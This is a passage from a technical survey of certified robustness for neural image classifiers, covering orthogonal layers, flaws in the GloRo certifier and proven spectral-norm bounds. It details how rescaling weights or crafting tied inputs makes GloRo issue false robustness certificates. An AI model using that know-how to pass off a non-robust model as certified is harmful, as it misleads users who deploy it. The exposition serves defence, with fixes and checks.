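which is exactly orthogonal. As Brau and colleagues explain, the layer computes a truncated version of the series for every input. If it stops after the power $A^m$, its norm is at most $1 + \|A\|^{m+1}/(m+1)!$. With m = 5, the possible excess is 0.14% when ‖A‖ = 1 but about 9% when ‖A‖ = 2, so a fixed number of terms is not enough without a bound on ‖A‖.

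Whether the truncated series stretches or shrinks vectors depends on the number of terms kept. The eigenvalues of A are purely imaginary, ±iλ, and the truncated series scales squared lengths along the corresponding directions as follows.

| Last power kept | Squared stretching factor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A² | 1 + λ⁴/4 | always stretches |
| A³ | 1 − λ⁴/12 + λ⁶/36 | never stretches if λ ≤ √3 |
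| A⁴ | 1 − λ⁶/72 + λ⁸/576 | never stretches if λ ≤ √8 |

Stopping the series after A³ or A⁴ is therefore sound in exact arithmetic for moderate A, although the result is not quite orthogonal. Stopping after A⁵ gives a map that stretches again for small λ, so adding a term can make a sound layer unsound.

Parseval networks do not build the constraint into the layer. They add a penalty to the training loss,

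$$\frac{\beta}{2}\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero only for an orthogonal matrix, but it competes with the classification loss, and training normally ends with some of it left. That remainder gives a valid bound. If $\|W^\top W - I\|_F$ is 0.1, the layer's norm is at most √1.1, about 1.05. Twenty such layers could stretch distances by a factor of 2.6.

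### LipNeXt's approximations

LipNeXt, the billion-parameter design by Hu and colleagues, enforces orthogonality through the optimiser. Its trainable mixing matrices start orthogonal, and each training step multiplies each matrix X by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix derived from the gradient. With the exact exponential, X would stay orthogonal throughout training.

The exact exponential takes a lot of computation, so LipNeXt truncates it according to the size of A. It stops after A² if ‖A‖_F is below 0.05, after A³ below 0.25 and after A⁴ below 1, and uses the full exponential otherwise. Hu and colleagues chose these thresholds empirically. They acknowledge that truncation breaks exact orthogonality and that the errors can accumulate. By the table above, only the shortest version can stretch distances. Its threshold keeps λ below 0.036, which limits the stretch to about two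 parts in ten million per step, or 0.2% over 10,000 steps. Always keeping A³ would remove this stretch but require one more matrix multiplication.

At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), LipNeXt computes the singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^\top$ of every such matrix and replaces X with $UV^\top$, the nearest orthogonal matrix. Truncation errors therefore build up for one epoch at most. Lookahead, a technique that periodically averages recent weights, introduces another approximation. LipNeXt adds up the recent updates A and applies half their sum through the same truncated exponential. Treating the sum as equivalent to the separate steps changes which orthogonal matrix the optimiser reaches, but does not itself break orthogonality.

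More seriously, the printed pseudocode omits a step in the paper's update equation. The equation multiplies the projected gradient by $X^\top$ and takes the skew-symmetric part before applying the exponential. The pseudocode applies the exponential directly to the averaged and rescaled projected gradient, which is generally not skew-symmetric. For example, if $X$ is a quarter-turn rotation in two dimensions, the projected gradient is a multiple of the identity, so the printed update enlarges or shrinks $X$ instead of rotating it. Code that followed the pseudocode literally would restore orthogonality only through the reset at the end of each epoch.

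When Hu and colleagues removed the reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. This comparison doesn't show whether the constraint still held. If the matrices had drifted above norm 1, the 72.3% would include unproven certificates.

The LipNeXt paper says that training used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about eight significant binary digits, so rounding a weight can change it by up to 0.4%. The paper does not name the format used for certification or describe any check that the final matrices are orthogonal. The two-billion-parameter model's certified accuracies on ImageNet, 41.2% at radius 36/255 and 22.4% at radius 1, were calculated on the assumption that these matrices are orthogonal.

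The remaining error could be negligible, since a reset in 32-bit arithmetic leaves a matrix very close to orthogonal. But the model has 32 blocks, and each block multiplies by three of these matrices. If each of the 96 multiplications stretched distances by 0.1%, together they could stretch them by 10%, and a claimed radius of 1 would be proved only up to 0.91. Computing $W^\top W - I$ for each final matrix would mostly settle whether the error is negligible, and would take one matrix multiplication per matrix.

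There is less reason to doubt the other parts of a block. LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel, with circular padding, instead of learning a spatial kernel. The shift only rearranges values, so it preserves distances exactly, even in floating-point arithmetic.

### Errors outside the layers

A correct Lipschitz constant for the network can still give a wrong radius if the input passes through another operation first. Image classifiers usually standardise an input x to z = (x − μ)/s, where μ is a mean and s a standard deviation, before the first layer. A change of length δ in x becomes a change of length δ/s in z, so a network with Lipschitz constant L with respect to z has constant L/s with respect to x. When colour channels have different standard deviations, dividing L by the smallest one gives a valid upper bound.

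Suppose the small example network from the first section receives standardised inputs with s = 0.25. At z = (1, 0.2), its certified radius is 0.636 in standardised units. In the original units, the certified radius is 0.159 and the true robust radius is 0.201. A certifier that reported 0.636 in the original units would therefore issue a false certificate, even though it had calculated every norm correctly.

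The same care applies to any fixed processing before the certified part. Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, build layers that are actually circular, so the Fourier formula gives their exact norms. In one experiment, they place these layers on top of a frozen image network and report certified radii in its feature space. They label the radii correctly and describe the bounds as diagnostics, not robustness guarantees. Converting such a radius to pixel space would require dividing it by a Lipschitz constant for the frozen network.

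Hu and colleagues state a theorem that, with circular padding, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. This is false on an image three pixels wide, where a kernel with one row (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and zeros elsewhere also preserves all distances. The proof treats an inequality as an equality, but the theorem holds if each side of the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels long for a k × k kernel. LipNeXt's certificates depend only on the converse, that shifting pixels preserves distances, which is correct.

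Delattre and colleagues also state one theorem slightly too strongly. They claim that Gram iteration, used with any matrix norm that satisfies ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖, gives an upper bound on the spectral norm even before the first step. The largest row sum of absolute values is such a norm, but it equals 1 for the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), whose spectral norm is √2. The claim is correct after one or more steps, so an algorithm that always takes a step is unaffected.

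A false inequality in the bound itself would do more damage. Methods that improve on the product of norms have to use more properties of ReLU, and one plausible property is false. For a single input, the outputs of two ReLUs never differ by more than the numbers that enter them. But between two inputs, the changes in the outputs can differ by more than the changes in the incoming numbers. For example, in the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the incoming numbers x and x − 1 always change by the same amount, yet the function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. A certifier that assumed otherwise could give this function a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certify an unlimited radius for a prediction that changes within a distance of 1.

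## Three exploitable flaws in a published certifier

GloRo's theorem is correct, but Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in its public code that can make it issue false certificates. Two are programming errors, one in the power iteration that estimates each layer's norm and the other in the comparison that decides whether to certify. The third is underflow, in which a result too small for the number format becomes zero.

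### Small weights shrink the vector

Power iteration rescales its vector after every step. Dividing by the vector's length would fail for a vector of length zero, so GloRo's code adds a small constant to the divisor:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{M^\top M v}{\|M^\top M v\| + 10^{-9}}.$$

For a layer of ordinary size, the added constant makes no practical difference. But if $M^\top M v$ is much shorter than 10⁻⁹, the divisor is far too large, and the new vector has a length much less than 1. The next step starts from this vector and shrinks it further.

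Tobler and colleagues demonstrate the error on a network with one input, one hidden neuron with weight w = 10⁻⁵, and two outputs with weights 1 and −1. For an input x, the scores are wx and −wx, so the decision boundary is at 0. The hidden neuron must have no ReLU, because a ReLU would make both scores zero for every negative input. The margin is 2wx, so a valid margin Lipschitz constant must be at least 2 × 10⁻⁵.

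The vector in this power iteration is a single number v, and each step replaces it as follows:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{w^2 v}{w^2 v + 10^{-9}}.$$

With w² = 10⁻¹⁰ and a start of 1, the values are 1/11, 1/111, 1/1111 and so on, about ten times smaller each time.

A short vector would do no harm if the code then computed ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ exactly, because that ratio doesn't depend on the length of v. For a single weight it always equals w. The final division must therefore go wrong too. Tobler and colleagues do not print its formula, but a second safety constant would explain their result:

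$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{w^2v^2}{v^2 + 10^{-9}}}.$$

After four steps this gives 9.4346 × 10⁻⁶, and their reported estimate is 9.434563 × 10⁻⁶. The table gives the same formula's values for more steps. Its last column is the radius the certifier would certify at the input 1, where the true robust radius is 1.

| Steps | v | Estimated norm | Margin constant | Claimed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
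| 2 | 9.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.000 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.994 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.999 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 |
| 4 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.435 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.887 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.06 |
| 5 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.737 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.47 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.65 |
| 6 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.845 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.69 × 10⁻⁷ | 35.1 |

GloRo's code produced the four-step constant, 1.887 × 10⁻⁵. With this constant, the certifier would return a radius of 1.06 at the input 1, although the input −0.05 lies within that distance and belongs to the other class.

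More iterations make the power-iteration estimate worse here, although they normally improve it. If users run the iteration to convergence, as Leino, Wang and Fredrikson instruct in the documentation for the *gloro* code package, the vector converges to zero.

The error has a sharp threshold at ‖M‖ = √10⁻⁹, about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Along the top singular direction, the vector's length settles at 1 − 10⁻⁹/‖M‖² if ‖M‖ is above this threshold, and otherwise falls towards zero. For a layer with norm 10⁻⁴, the vector keeps a length of 0.9 and the estimate is almost exact.

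### Turning an ordinary classifier into a "robust" one

Anyone can push a layer below that threshold without changing what the network computes. Because ReLU(z/2) = ReLU(z)/2, halving one layer's weights (and its biases, if it has any) and doubling the next layer's weights leaves every score the same. The product of the true norms also stays the same, because one norm halves and the other doubles. In binary floating-point arithmetic, halving and doubling cause no rounding error unless a number leaves the format's range. A layer with norm 1 falls below the threshold after 15 halvings.

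The error can be large even for the small example network from the first section. Suppose someone divides its first layer, diag(2, 1), by 2¹⁷ and multiplies its output layer by 2¹⁷. The scores do not change, and the correct product bound is still 2.83. But ten steps of the faulty iteration, with the final division as reconstructed above, would give about 0.032 instead, even from the best possible starting vector. The claimed radius at (1, 0.2) would rise from 0.636 to about 56.

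Tobler and colleagues carried out this attack on an MNIST classifier. They trained it without trying to make it robust, and it reached 98.45% accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. GloRo computes the last layer's contribution directly from differences between its rows, so that part of the constant grew by the correct factor. But the estimate for the second-to-last layer shrank too much, which made the final constants far too small.

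GloRo's code then reported a VRA of 98.42% at radius 1.58, so it certified nearly all of the 9,845 test images, out of 10,000, that the model classified correctly. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified, so the model's true robust accuracy is at most about 13%.

Brau and colleagues describe this result inaccurately. They write that adversarial examples were found for a "greater ratio" than the 98.42% certified, but the 8,682 images with adversarial examples are only 86.8% of the test set.

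A well-informed user might have distrusted the 98.42%, because the best VRA that Leino and colleagues list for MNIST at this radius is 62.8%, which they describe as the state of the art for deterministic certification. However, an attacker could aim for a believable figure by choosing a milder rescaling. The factor doesn't have to be a power of 2, and the computed constant changes smoothly with it.

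### A tie for first place removes the check

The second flaw is in ⊥, the extra score that makes GloRo abstain when it is the highest. Leino and colleagues compare abstaining in this way to attaching a routine that returns a prediction only when it can certify it. If j is the winning class, ⊥ should be

$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\,\left(y_i + L_{ij}\,\varepsilon\right).$$

To leave the winner out of the maximum, the code replaces its entry with minus infinity. But it identifies the winner by its score instead of its position, and so computes

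$$m_i = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } y_i = y_j,\\ y_i + L_{ij}\,\varepsilon & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad y_\bot = \max_i m_i.$$

Every class that ties with the winner also gets minus infinity. If all the scores are equal, every entry becomes minus infinity, so ⊥ does too, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius.

Tobler and colleagues' example is the earlier one-input network with its first weight changed to 0.9. At the input 0, both scores are 0, and the program breaks the tie by picking the first class, as standard software does. The margin constant is 1.8, so ⊥ should be 1.8ε, and the network should abstain at every positive radius. Instead, the code certifies the input at every radius, although every negative input, however close to 0, belongs to the second class.

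The formula also fails when only some classes tie. Take the scores 2, 2 and 0.5, with all margin constants equal to 1. The correct ⊥ is 2 + ε, so the network should abstain. The code ignores the tied competitor and computes 0.5 + ε, which certifies the first class at any radius below 1.5. The flaw requires an exact tie. If the scores differ even in their last digit, the code keeps the competitor in the comparison and abstains at any useful radius.

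An attacker who knows the network's architecture and weights can search for an input whose scores tie. Tobler and colleagues do this by using gradient descent on the input to minimise the mean absolute score, which pushes all the scores towards zero. They tested three models, which classify MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and for each one found inputs that GloRo's code would certify at any radius.

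The attacker doesn't need to search for those models. None of them has bias terms, so an all-zero input produces zeros in every layer and ten equal scores at the output. The search is usually necessary on a network with biases.

Masking only the winning class's position fixes this flaw. A tied class then contributes $y_j + L_{ij}\varepsilon$ to the maximum, so the network abstains whenever $L_{ij}\varepsilon > 0$.

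### Weights too small to square

The third flaw makes GloRo's code compute a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero. Tobler and colleagues' example is a network with one input and two outputs, with weights of about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ and −1.18 × 10⁻³⁸. This is the smallest magnitude that float32, the usual 32-bit format, stores with full precision. The network assigns positive inputs to the first class and negative inputs to the second. Its true margin constant is the difference between the weights, 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, but the code computes 0 and therefore certifies every output at every radius. For example, it certifies the inputs 1 and −1 at radius 2, even though they belong to different classes.

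Tiny weights shrink the margins and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so they do not make a network robust. The ratio between the two determines the certified radius, and it stays the same until one of them becomes zero.

The likely cause is the squaring step in the formula for a vector's length. Float32 can represent 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸ but not its square, about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶, which becomes zero. If this is the cause, the flaw also affects much larger weights than those in the example. GloRo runs on TensorFlow, and Murray notes that TensorFlow replaces any float32 result below about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ with zero, so the square of any number below about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ would become zero.

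This underflow is avoidable, although Tobler and colleagues call the flaw an inevitable result of floating-point arithmetic. Code can divide the vector by its largest entry before squaring and multiply the result by that entry afterwards. Some rounding is still inevitable, and ordinary rounding can leave the result slightly too small, so a sound certifier would also have to round it upwards.

### The model publisher and the input supplier

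An attacker who publishes a model can use the first and third flaws, because both depend on the weights. Rescaling between layers works for either one. The attack gives the model a false reputation for robustness. Users who download it see normal test accuracy, and they get the same high VRA when they run their own unmodified copy of GloRo. They may then deploy a model that is as easy to fool as any ordinary network, even though GloRo certifies its predictions as robust.

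Tobler and colleagues also describe a publisher who supplies only the initial weights and leaves the training to the victim. They say the first flaw can survive robust training, but their evidence for this is weaker. In the toy examples, they chose training data that left the weights unchanged, and in the MNIST attack, they rescaled the weights after training. Training on real data might move the weights out of the dangerous range.

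An attacker who supplies an input can use the second flaw to get a false certificate for that one input, at whatever radius the system requires, without altering the model. This is useful against a system that acts automatically on certified predictions and sends the rest to a person.

The attacker has little control over the answer, however, because the program always returns the first class when all the scores tie. A tie between only the top two scores would allow more choice, since the attacker could look for a point on the boundary between two chosen classes. The program would return whichever of the two comes first in its list, and would certify it if the other scores were low enough. Tobler and colleagues demonstrate only a tie among all the scores.

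Fixing all three flaws would stop these attacks, but Murray shows that a publisher could still cause false certificates by using large biases to magnify the network's own rounding errors.

### Whether ordinary models are at risk

One can object that nobody trains a network with a layer norm of 10⁻⁵, and that natural images almost never produce exact ties. Tobler and colleagues' own measurements support this objection. GloRo's code agreed closely with proven norm bounds on MNIST, and also did so for two other models trained with GloRo's method.

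| Model | Radius | Certified by GloRo's code | Certified with proven bounds | Difference in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.76% | 95.74% | 2 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.70% | 83.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.42% | 46.12% | 30 |

The 37 extra certificates may be correct. GloRo's estimates may be slightly too low, the proven bounds may be slightly too high, or both, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The corresponding VRA figures differ by at most 0.22 percentage points, which is far too little for the first or third flaw to have seriously affected these models.

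The objection is reasonable for the first and third flaws when users train the model themselves. It doesn't hold for someone who downloads a model, because they couldn't tell the rescaled MNIST classifier from an ordinary one by its behavior. It also fails for the second flaw, since the attack with tied scores worked on the three models in the table. Natural images may never trigger that flaw, but people use certificates because an adversary may choose the input.

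Tobler and colleagues conclude that GloRo's code is good enough for training, but that safety- and security-critical systems should use a verified certifier once training is done. They reported the two programming errors as issues 8 and 9 in the public code repository. OpenTrain, a website that compares implementations of research papers, dates the repository's latest change to 7 August 2025 but does not describe it. The documentation for version 1.1.1 of the package mentions neither error.

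Neither source confirms a fix, so anyone who uses the package should test the installed version on the toy networks. With a first weight of 10⁻⁵, the margin constant should be at least 2 × 10⁻⁵ for any number of iterations. With a first weight of 0.9, the network should abstain at the input 0 for every positive radius.

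## Bounding the spectral norm from above

Even if GloRo's three flaws were fixed, it would still use power iteration, which can underestimate the spectral norms. A sound certifier needs upper bounds on these norms. The bounds must also be tight, because overestimates multiply across layers and shrink the certified radius.

### Bounds from a single formula

Two upper bounds on σ₁ can be computed without iteration. One is the Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$, which equals $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}$ and so is at least σ₁. The other is $\sqrt{\|M\|_1\|M\|_\infty}$, where $\|M\|_1$ is the largest column sum of absolute values and $\|M\|_\infty$ is the largest row sum. For diag(2, 1), where σ₁ = 2, the Frobenius norm is √5, about 2.236, and the second bound is exactly 2.

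Both are much looser on large matrices. Rump (2011), in *Verified Bounds for Singular Values, in Particular for the Spectral Norm*, notes that either can be too large by a factor of √n for an n × n matrix, and that a factor of √n/2 is typical, which is about 5.7 for a layer with 128 inputs and outputs. Murray found a similar excess in trained classifiers, where these formulas overstated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16 and the product of the norms by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. A factor of 10⁴ would reduce a correct certified radius of 0.3 to 0.00003.

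For a matrix B with no negative entries, power iteration itself can give an upper bound. Rump uses a theorem of Collatz, which holds for every vector x with only positive entries:

$$\|B\|^2 \le \max_i \frac{(B^\top B x)_i}{x_i}.$$

For diag(2, 1) and the start (0.001, 1), from which ordinary power iteration gave too low an estimate for several steps, the two ratios are 4 and 1, so the bound is 2 at the first step. For a matrix M with entries of both signs, the theorem can bound the norm of |M|, the matrix of absolute values, which is at least ‖M‖. But taking absolute values removes all cancellation between positive and negative weights, so the result can again be too large by a factor of √n.

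### Squaring the matrix

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* starts from the Frobenius norm and removes its excess step by step. The method repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose:

$$M_0 = M, \qquad M_{k+1} = M_k^\top M_k.$$

The singular values of $X^\top X$ are the squares of those of X, so each step squares the spectral norm. After k steps the norm is $\|M\|^{2^k}$, and k square roots return it to the original scale. Since the Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm,

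$$\|M\| = \|M_k\|^{1/2^k} \le \|M_k\|_F^{1/2^k}.$$

The bound tightens as k grows because taking the $2^k$-th root also shrinks the factor by which the Frobenius norm overestimates the spectral norm. If M has r nonzero singular values, the Frobenius norm of $M_k$ is at most √r times its spectral norm, so the bound after taking the root is at most $r^{1/2^{k+1}}$ times ‖M‖.

For the first layer of the small example network, the matrices are diag(2, 1), diag(4, 1), diag(16, 1) and so on. The last two columns of the table show the network's certificate at (1, 0.2) computed with each bound. The true robust radius at that point is 0.805.

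| Steps | Frobenius norm of the current matrix | Bound on the layer's norm | Margin constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 | 2.236 | 3.162 | 0.569 |
| 1 | √17 | 2.031 | 2.872 | 0.627 |
| 2 | √257 | 2.001 | 2.830 | 0.636 |
| 3 | √65537 | 2.000002 | 2.828 | 0.636 |

Every row gives a true certificate, however early the iteration stops, and there is no starting vector for an attacker to exploit.

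When the largest singular value is larger than the second, the paper proves superlinear convergence of order 2 − ε for any small ε, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. When the two are equal, the error only halves with each step. Even then, the bound for a matrix with 512 equal singular values is at most 0.08% too high after twelve steps.

Each Gram step requires a matrix–matrix product. For an n × n matrix, this takes on the order of n³ operations, compared with n² for a step of power iteration, and the program has to hold the whole matrix in memory. But far fewer steps are enough, because twelve Gram steps raise $M^\top M$ to the 2,048th power. The paper's timings on a graphics processor for random 2000 × 1000 matrices were as follows.

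| Method | Relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 10 steps | 3.3% too low | 1.1 ms |
| Power iteration, 100 steps | 0.14% too low | 10 ms |
| Power iteration, 1,000 steps | 0.0002% too low | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration, 10 steps | 0.0007% too high | 1.8 ms |
| Gram iteration, 12 steps | 4 × 10⁻¹² too high | 2.1 ms |
| Full singular value decomposition | reference | 1,470 ms |

### What rounding does to the bound

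The proof that the Gram iteration bound never falls below the spectral norm assumes exact arithmetic. Once the bound has converged, it has no margin above the norm, so a single downward rounding can take it below the true value.

The numbers also leave the range of ordinary formats. If a layer has norm 2, the matrix after twelve steps has norm 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, while float64, the usual 64-bit format, ends near 2¹⁰²⁴. A norm of ½ would underflow to zero in the same way, and the program would return a bound of zero. Implementations therefore divide each product by some positive number c, usually its Frobenius norm, and multiply by the same c on the way back:

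$$\|M_k\| = \sqrt{c\,\left\|\frac{M_k^\top M_k}{c}\right\|}.$$

This identity holds for any positive c, so c need not be accurate. Omitting the multiplication that undoes the scaling would make the result meaningless as a bound.

### Gram iteration with exact fractions

Tobler and colleagues avoid rounding by storing every number as a ratio of two integers of any length. But each exact product roughly doubles the number of digits, so after twelve steps the entries would be thousands of times as long as the original weights. To prevent this, their program truncates every entry to 16 decimal places after rescaling.

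The cut changes the matrix, and the program accounts for the change. It subtracts the truncated matrix $\tilde M$ from the exact one, which gives the error matrix E without any uncertainty. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|M_k\| \le \sqrt{c\,(\|\tilde M\| + \|E\|)}.$$

The program stores c and an upper bound on $\|E\|_F$ for each step. At the end it bounds the Frobenius norm of the last matrix, then applies this formula from the last step back to the first. The added error is tiny, with $\|E\|_F$ below 3.1 × 10⁻¹³ even for a 3072 × 3072 matrix, the largest in their CIFAR-10 model. If a product is the zero matrix, the program sets c to 1, which avoids division by zero without the added constant that made GloRo's code unsound.

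Square roots need separate care, because the root of a fraction is usually not a fraction. The program uses Heron's method, which improves a guess r for √x by averaging it with x/r. The new guess is never too small, since

$$\frac12\left(r + \frac{x}{r}\right) - \sqrt{x} = \frac{(r-\sqrt{x})^2}{2r} \ge 0.$$

The method can therefore stop at any point and still return an upper bound. Tobler and colleagues start from the larger of 1 and x, and stop when a step changes the guess by at most 10⁻¹¹.

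That tolerance is absolute, so the method can stop far from the correct root when the number is very small. The network that made GloRo compute a Lipschitz constant of zero has a true margin constant of about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸, which the certifier computes as the square root of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶. The method starts from r = 1, and the term x/r is negligible, so each step halves the guess. The step from 2⁻³⁶ to 2⁻³⁷ is the first one smaller than 10⁻¹¹, so the method stops and returns 2⁻³⁷, about 7.3 × 10⁻¹².

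This bound is sound but about 3 × 10²⁶ times too large. At the input 1, where the true robust radius is 1, it would certify a radius of only about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. A tolerance relative to the current guess would let the iteration continue and give a close bound. The problem barely affects layers of ordinary size. For the toy network with a first weight w of 10⁻⁵, the certifier returned about 2.002w, and the exact value is 2w.

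### Gram iteration in float64

Arithmetic in exact fractions is slow, and almost all the work is in the matrix products. Murray's version computes them in float64 and adds a proven bound on their rounding error. The remaining arithmetic involves far fewer numbers and mostly stays in exact fractions.

To bound the error, let A have p rows and q columns. Each entry of $A^\top A$ is a dot product of two columns of A, with p terms. Float64 rounds each operation by a relative error of at most u = 2⁻⁵³, so the error in the entry for columns $a_i$ and $a_j$ is at most

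$$\gamma_p\,\|a_i\|\,\|a_j\| + \eta_p, \qquad \gamma_p = (1+u)^p - 1,$$

where $\eta_p$ is a minute allowance for underflow. Taking the Frobenius norm over all pairs of columns turns the first term into $\gamma_p\|A\|_F^2$ and the second into $\eta_p q$. The sum of these two, with an upper bound in place of $\|A\|_F$, is the error bound ξ. For p = 3072, $\gamma_p$ is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹³. The bound holds for any order of summation, so a fast matrix library can choose its own order.

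The algorithm repeats lines 3 to 6 once per Gram step.

| Line | Operation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy M into A | Float64 can store float32 weights exactly |
| 3 | Ñ ← AᵀA, in float64 | Squares the norm, with some rounding |
| 4 | c ← upper bound on the Frobenius norm of Ñ; ξ ← error bound for the product | Provides the scale and the size of the rounding error |
| 5 | A ← Ñ/c, rounded to float64; t ← bound on the change from this rounding | Keeps the entries in range for the next product |
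| 6 | δ ← t + ξ/c | Adds both errors on the new scale |
| 7 | s ← upper bound on the Frobenius norm of the final A | Starts the way back |
| 8–9 | s ← √(c(s + δ)), rounded up, from the last step to the first | Undoes the scaling and the squaring |
| 10 | Return s | s is at least ‖M‖ |

One chain of inequalities justifies the loop. With A for the matrix before a step and A′ for the matrix after it,

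$$\|A\|^2 \le \|\tilde N\| + \xi \le c\left(\|A'\| + t + \frac{\xi}{c}\right).$$

The first inequality covers the rounding of the product, and the second covers the rounding in line 5. ξ must be divided by c because that error arises before the rescaling, while t arises after it.

The upper bound on a Frobenius norm also needs protection. The program adds up the squared entries in float64, which may give too small a sum σ. If N is the number of entries, the true sum S exceeds σ by at most $\gamma_N S + \eta_N$, so

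$$S \le \frac{\sigma + \eta_N}{1-\gamma_N}.$$

Heron's method then computes the square root, rounded up. For the input layer of the CIFAR-10 model, which has about 1.6 million entries, the numerator of $\gamma_N$ as an exact fraction would have more than 80 million binary digits. Murray instead uses Nu/(1 − Nu), which is much shorter and still safe because it is slightly larger than $\gamma_N$.

Three runtime checks protect the assumptions of the proof:

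- Every entry of the product in line 3 must be finite.
- The float64 sum of squares must be finite.
- The number of entries must satisfy 2Nu < 1, so that the replacement for $\gamma_N$ is valid and below 1.

If a check fails, the program does not certify. This should not happen with ordinary models. The square of the largest float32 weight is about 10⁷⁷, far below the float64 limit of about 10³⁰⁸, and rescaling keeps the later matrices small. Small weights are safe too, since the square of the smallest positive float32 number is 2⁻²⁹⁸, well within the range of float64. Murray proved the algorithm correct in Rocq, a proof checker, but the published bounds come from a separate Python implementation that has no such proof.

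### From 19 hours to 20 seconds

Both implementations ran on laptops and bounded the norms of the same three classifiers.

| Model | Exact fractions | Float64 with error bounds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17 minutes | 5.5 seconds |
| Fashion MNIST | 20 minutes | 10.3 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 19 hours | 19.5 seconds |

The increase from 17 minutes to 19 hours is about 67-fold, roughly what we would expect if running time grows with the cube of the input size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and an MNIST image has 784, and the cube of their ratio is about 60.

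On CIFAR-10, the float64 version is about 3,500 times faster, but only partly because of the change in number format. The computers and programming languages also differed, and Murray used a shortcut. A matrix and its transpose have the same norm, so the iteration can start from $MM^\top$ instead of $M^\top M$. For the first CIFAR-10 layer, this replaces 3072 × 3072 matrices with 512 × 512 ones, so each step after the first takes 216 times fewer operations. Murray reports that this choice alone cut the time for that layer from minutes to seconds. The shortcut is also valid with exact fractions, so it could have saved much of the 19 hours there too.

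The faster computation gives bounds that are almost as tight. The two sets of bounds agree within a relative difference of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per layer, which over the eight hidden layers of the CIFAR-10 model could change a certified radius by at most about 3 parts in 10 billion. The number of Gram steps affects tightness far more, but twelve are enough here because, in exact arithmetic, the product of the eight bounds is then at most 0.5% above the product of the true norms for any weights.

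Running time grows more slowly with network width than the matrix products would suggest. For a series of five-layer networks trained on particle-physics data, it rose from 2.8 seconds at width 128 to 192 seconds at width 1,024, or about a factor of four per doubling, where cubic growth would give eight. This is probably because the exact arithmetic on the n² entries, which rescales them and measures the truncation error, takes more time than the float64 products.

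### Guessing a bound and proving it

A certifier can also start from an unproven estimate and prove that a slightly larger number is an upper bound. Rump developed this approach for computer-assisted proofs about differential equations. That field still uses such methods, for example in *Verified error bounds for the singular values of structured matrices* (2025).

The method takes a guess t and tests whether the matrix $t^2I - M^\top M$ is positive semidefinite, which means that $v^\top(t^2I - M^\top M)v \ge 0$ for every vector v. Written out, this condition is

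$$t^2\|v\|^2 - \|Mv\|^2 \ge 0,$$

so M stretches no vector by more than t. For diag(2, 1) and t = 2.01, the matrix is diag(0.0401, 3.0401), which passes. Three steps of power iteration from the bad start gave 1.006, and with that guess the first entry is about −2.99, so the test fails. A poor estimate thus leads to another attempt with a larger t and not to a false certificate.

The test attempts a Cholesky factorisation, which writes a symmetric matrix as $G^\top G$ with G triangular. This takes a square root for each row, and in exact arithmetic it finishes with positive roots only if the matrix is positive definite. With rounding, it might also finish for a matrix that is not quite positive definite, so Rump's program first subtracts a small amount from the diagonal to cover the largest possible rounding error. It also encloses the entries of $M^\top M$ in intervals, so that rounding in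 that product cannot affect the proof. If the factorisation finishes, t is a proven upper bound. If it breaks down, the test is inconclusive, because t may be too small, or too close to the norm for the test to confirm.

Rump suggests running a few steps of power iteration and raising the result by one part in a million to get $t$. Forming $M^\top M$ often causes numerical trouble because it squares the condition number, a measure of how strongly a problem magnifies errors. But the relevant condition number here is that of $t^2I - M^\top M$, which is only about 500,000 with this margin, however badly conditioned $M$ is.

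For an n × n matrix, a proof by one successful test takes about 4.7n³ operations, about a fifth of the 24n³ needed for twelve Gram steps with ordinary matrix products. In Rump's timings on matrices of size 1,000, the complete method took 14% longer than Matlab's standard norm function, which gives no guarantee.

None of the certifiers discussed so far uses this test, but it would suit some of them better than Gram iteration. GloRo already estimates the norm by power iteration, and a single factorisation could usually turn that estimate into a proven bound. The test would suit layers built to be orthogonal even better, because their singular values are all nearly equal, which is when Gram iteration converges most slowly. For an orthogonal matrix of size 1,024, twelve Gram steps give a bound 0.085% too high. Across 96 such matrices, the number that the largest LipNeXt model multiplies by, the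 excess would reach 8.5%. Using the test with a margin of one part in a million per matrix would reduce the excess to about 0.01%, while four more Gram steps would reduce it to about 0.5%.

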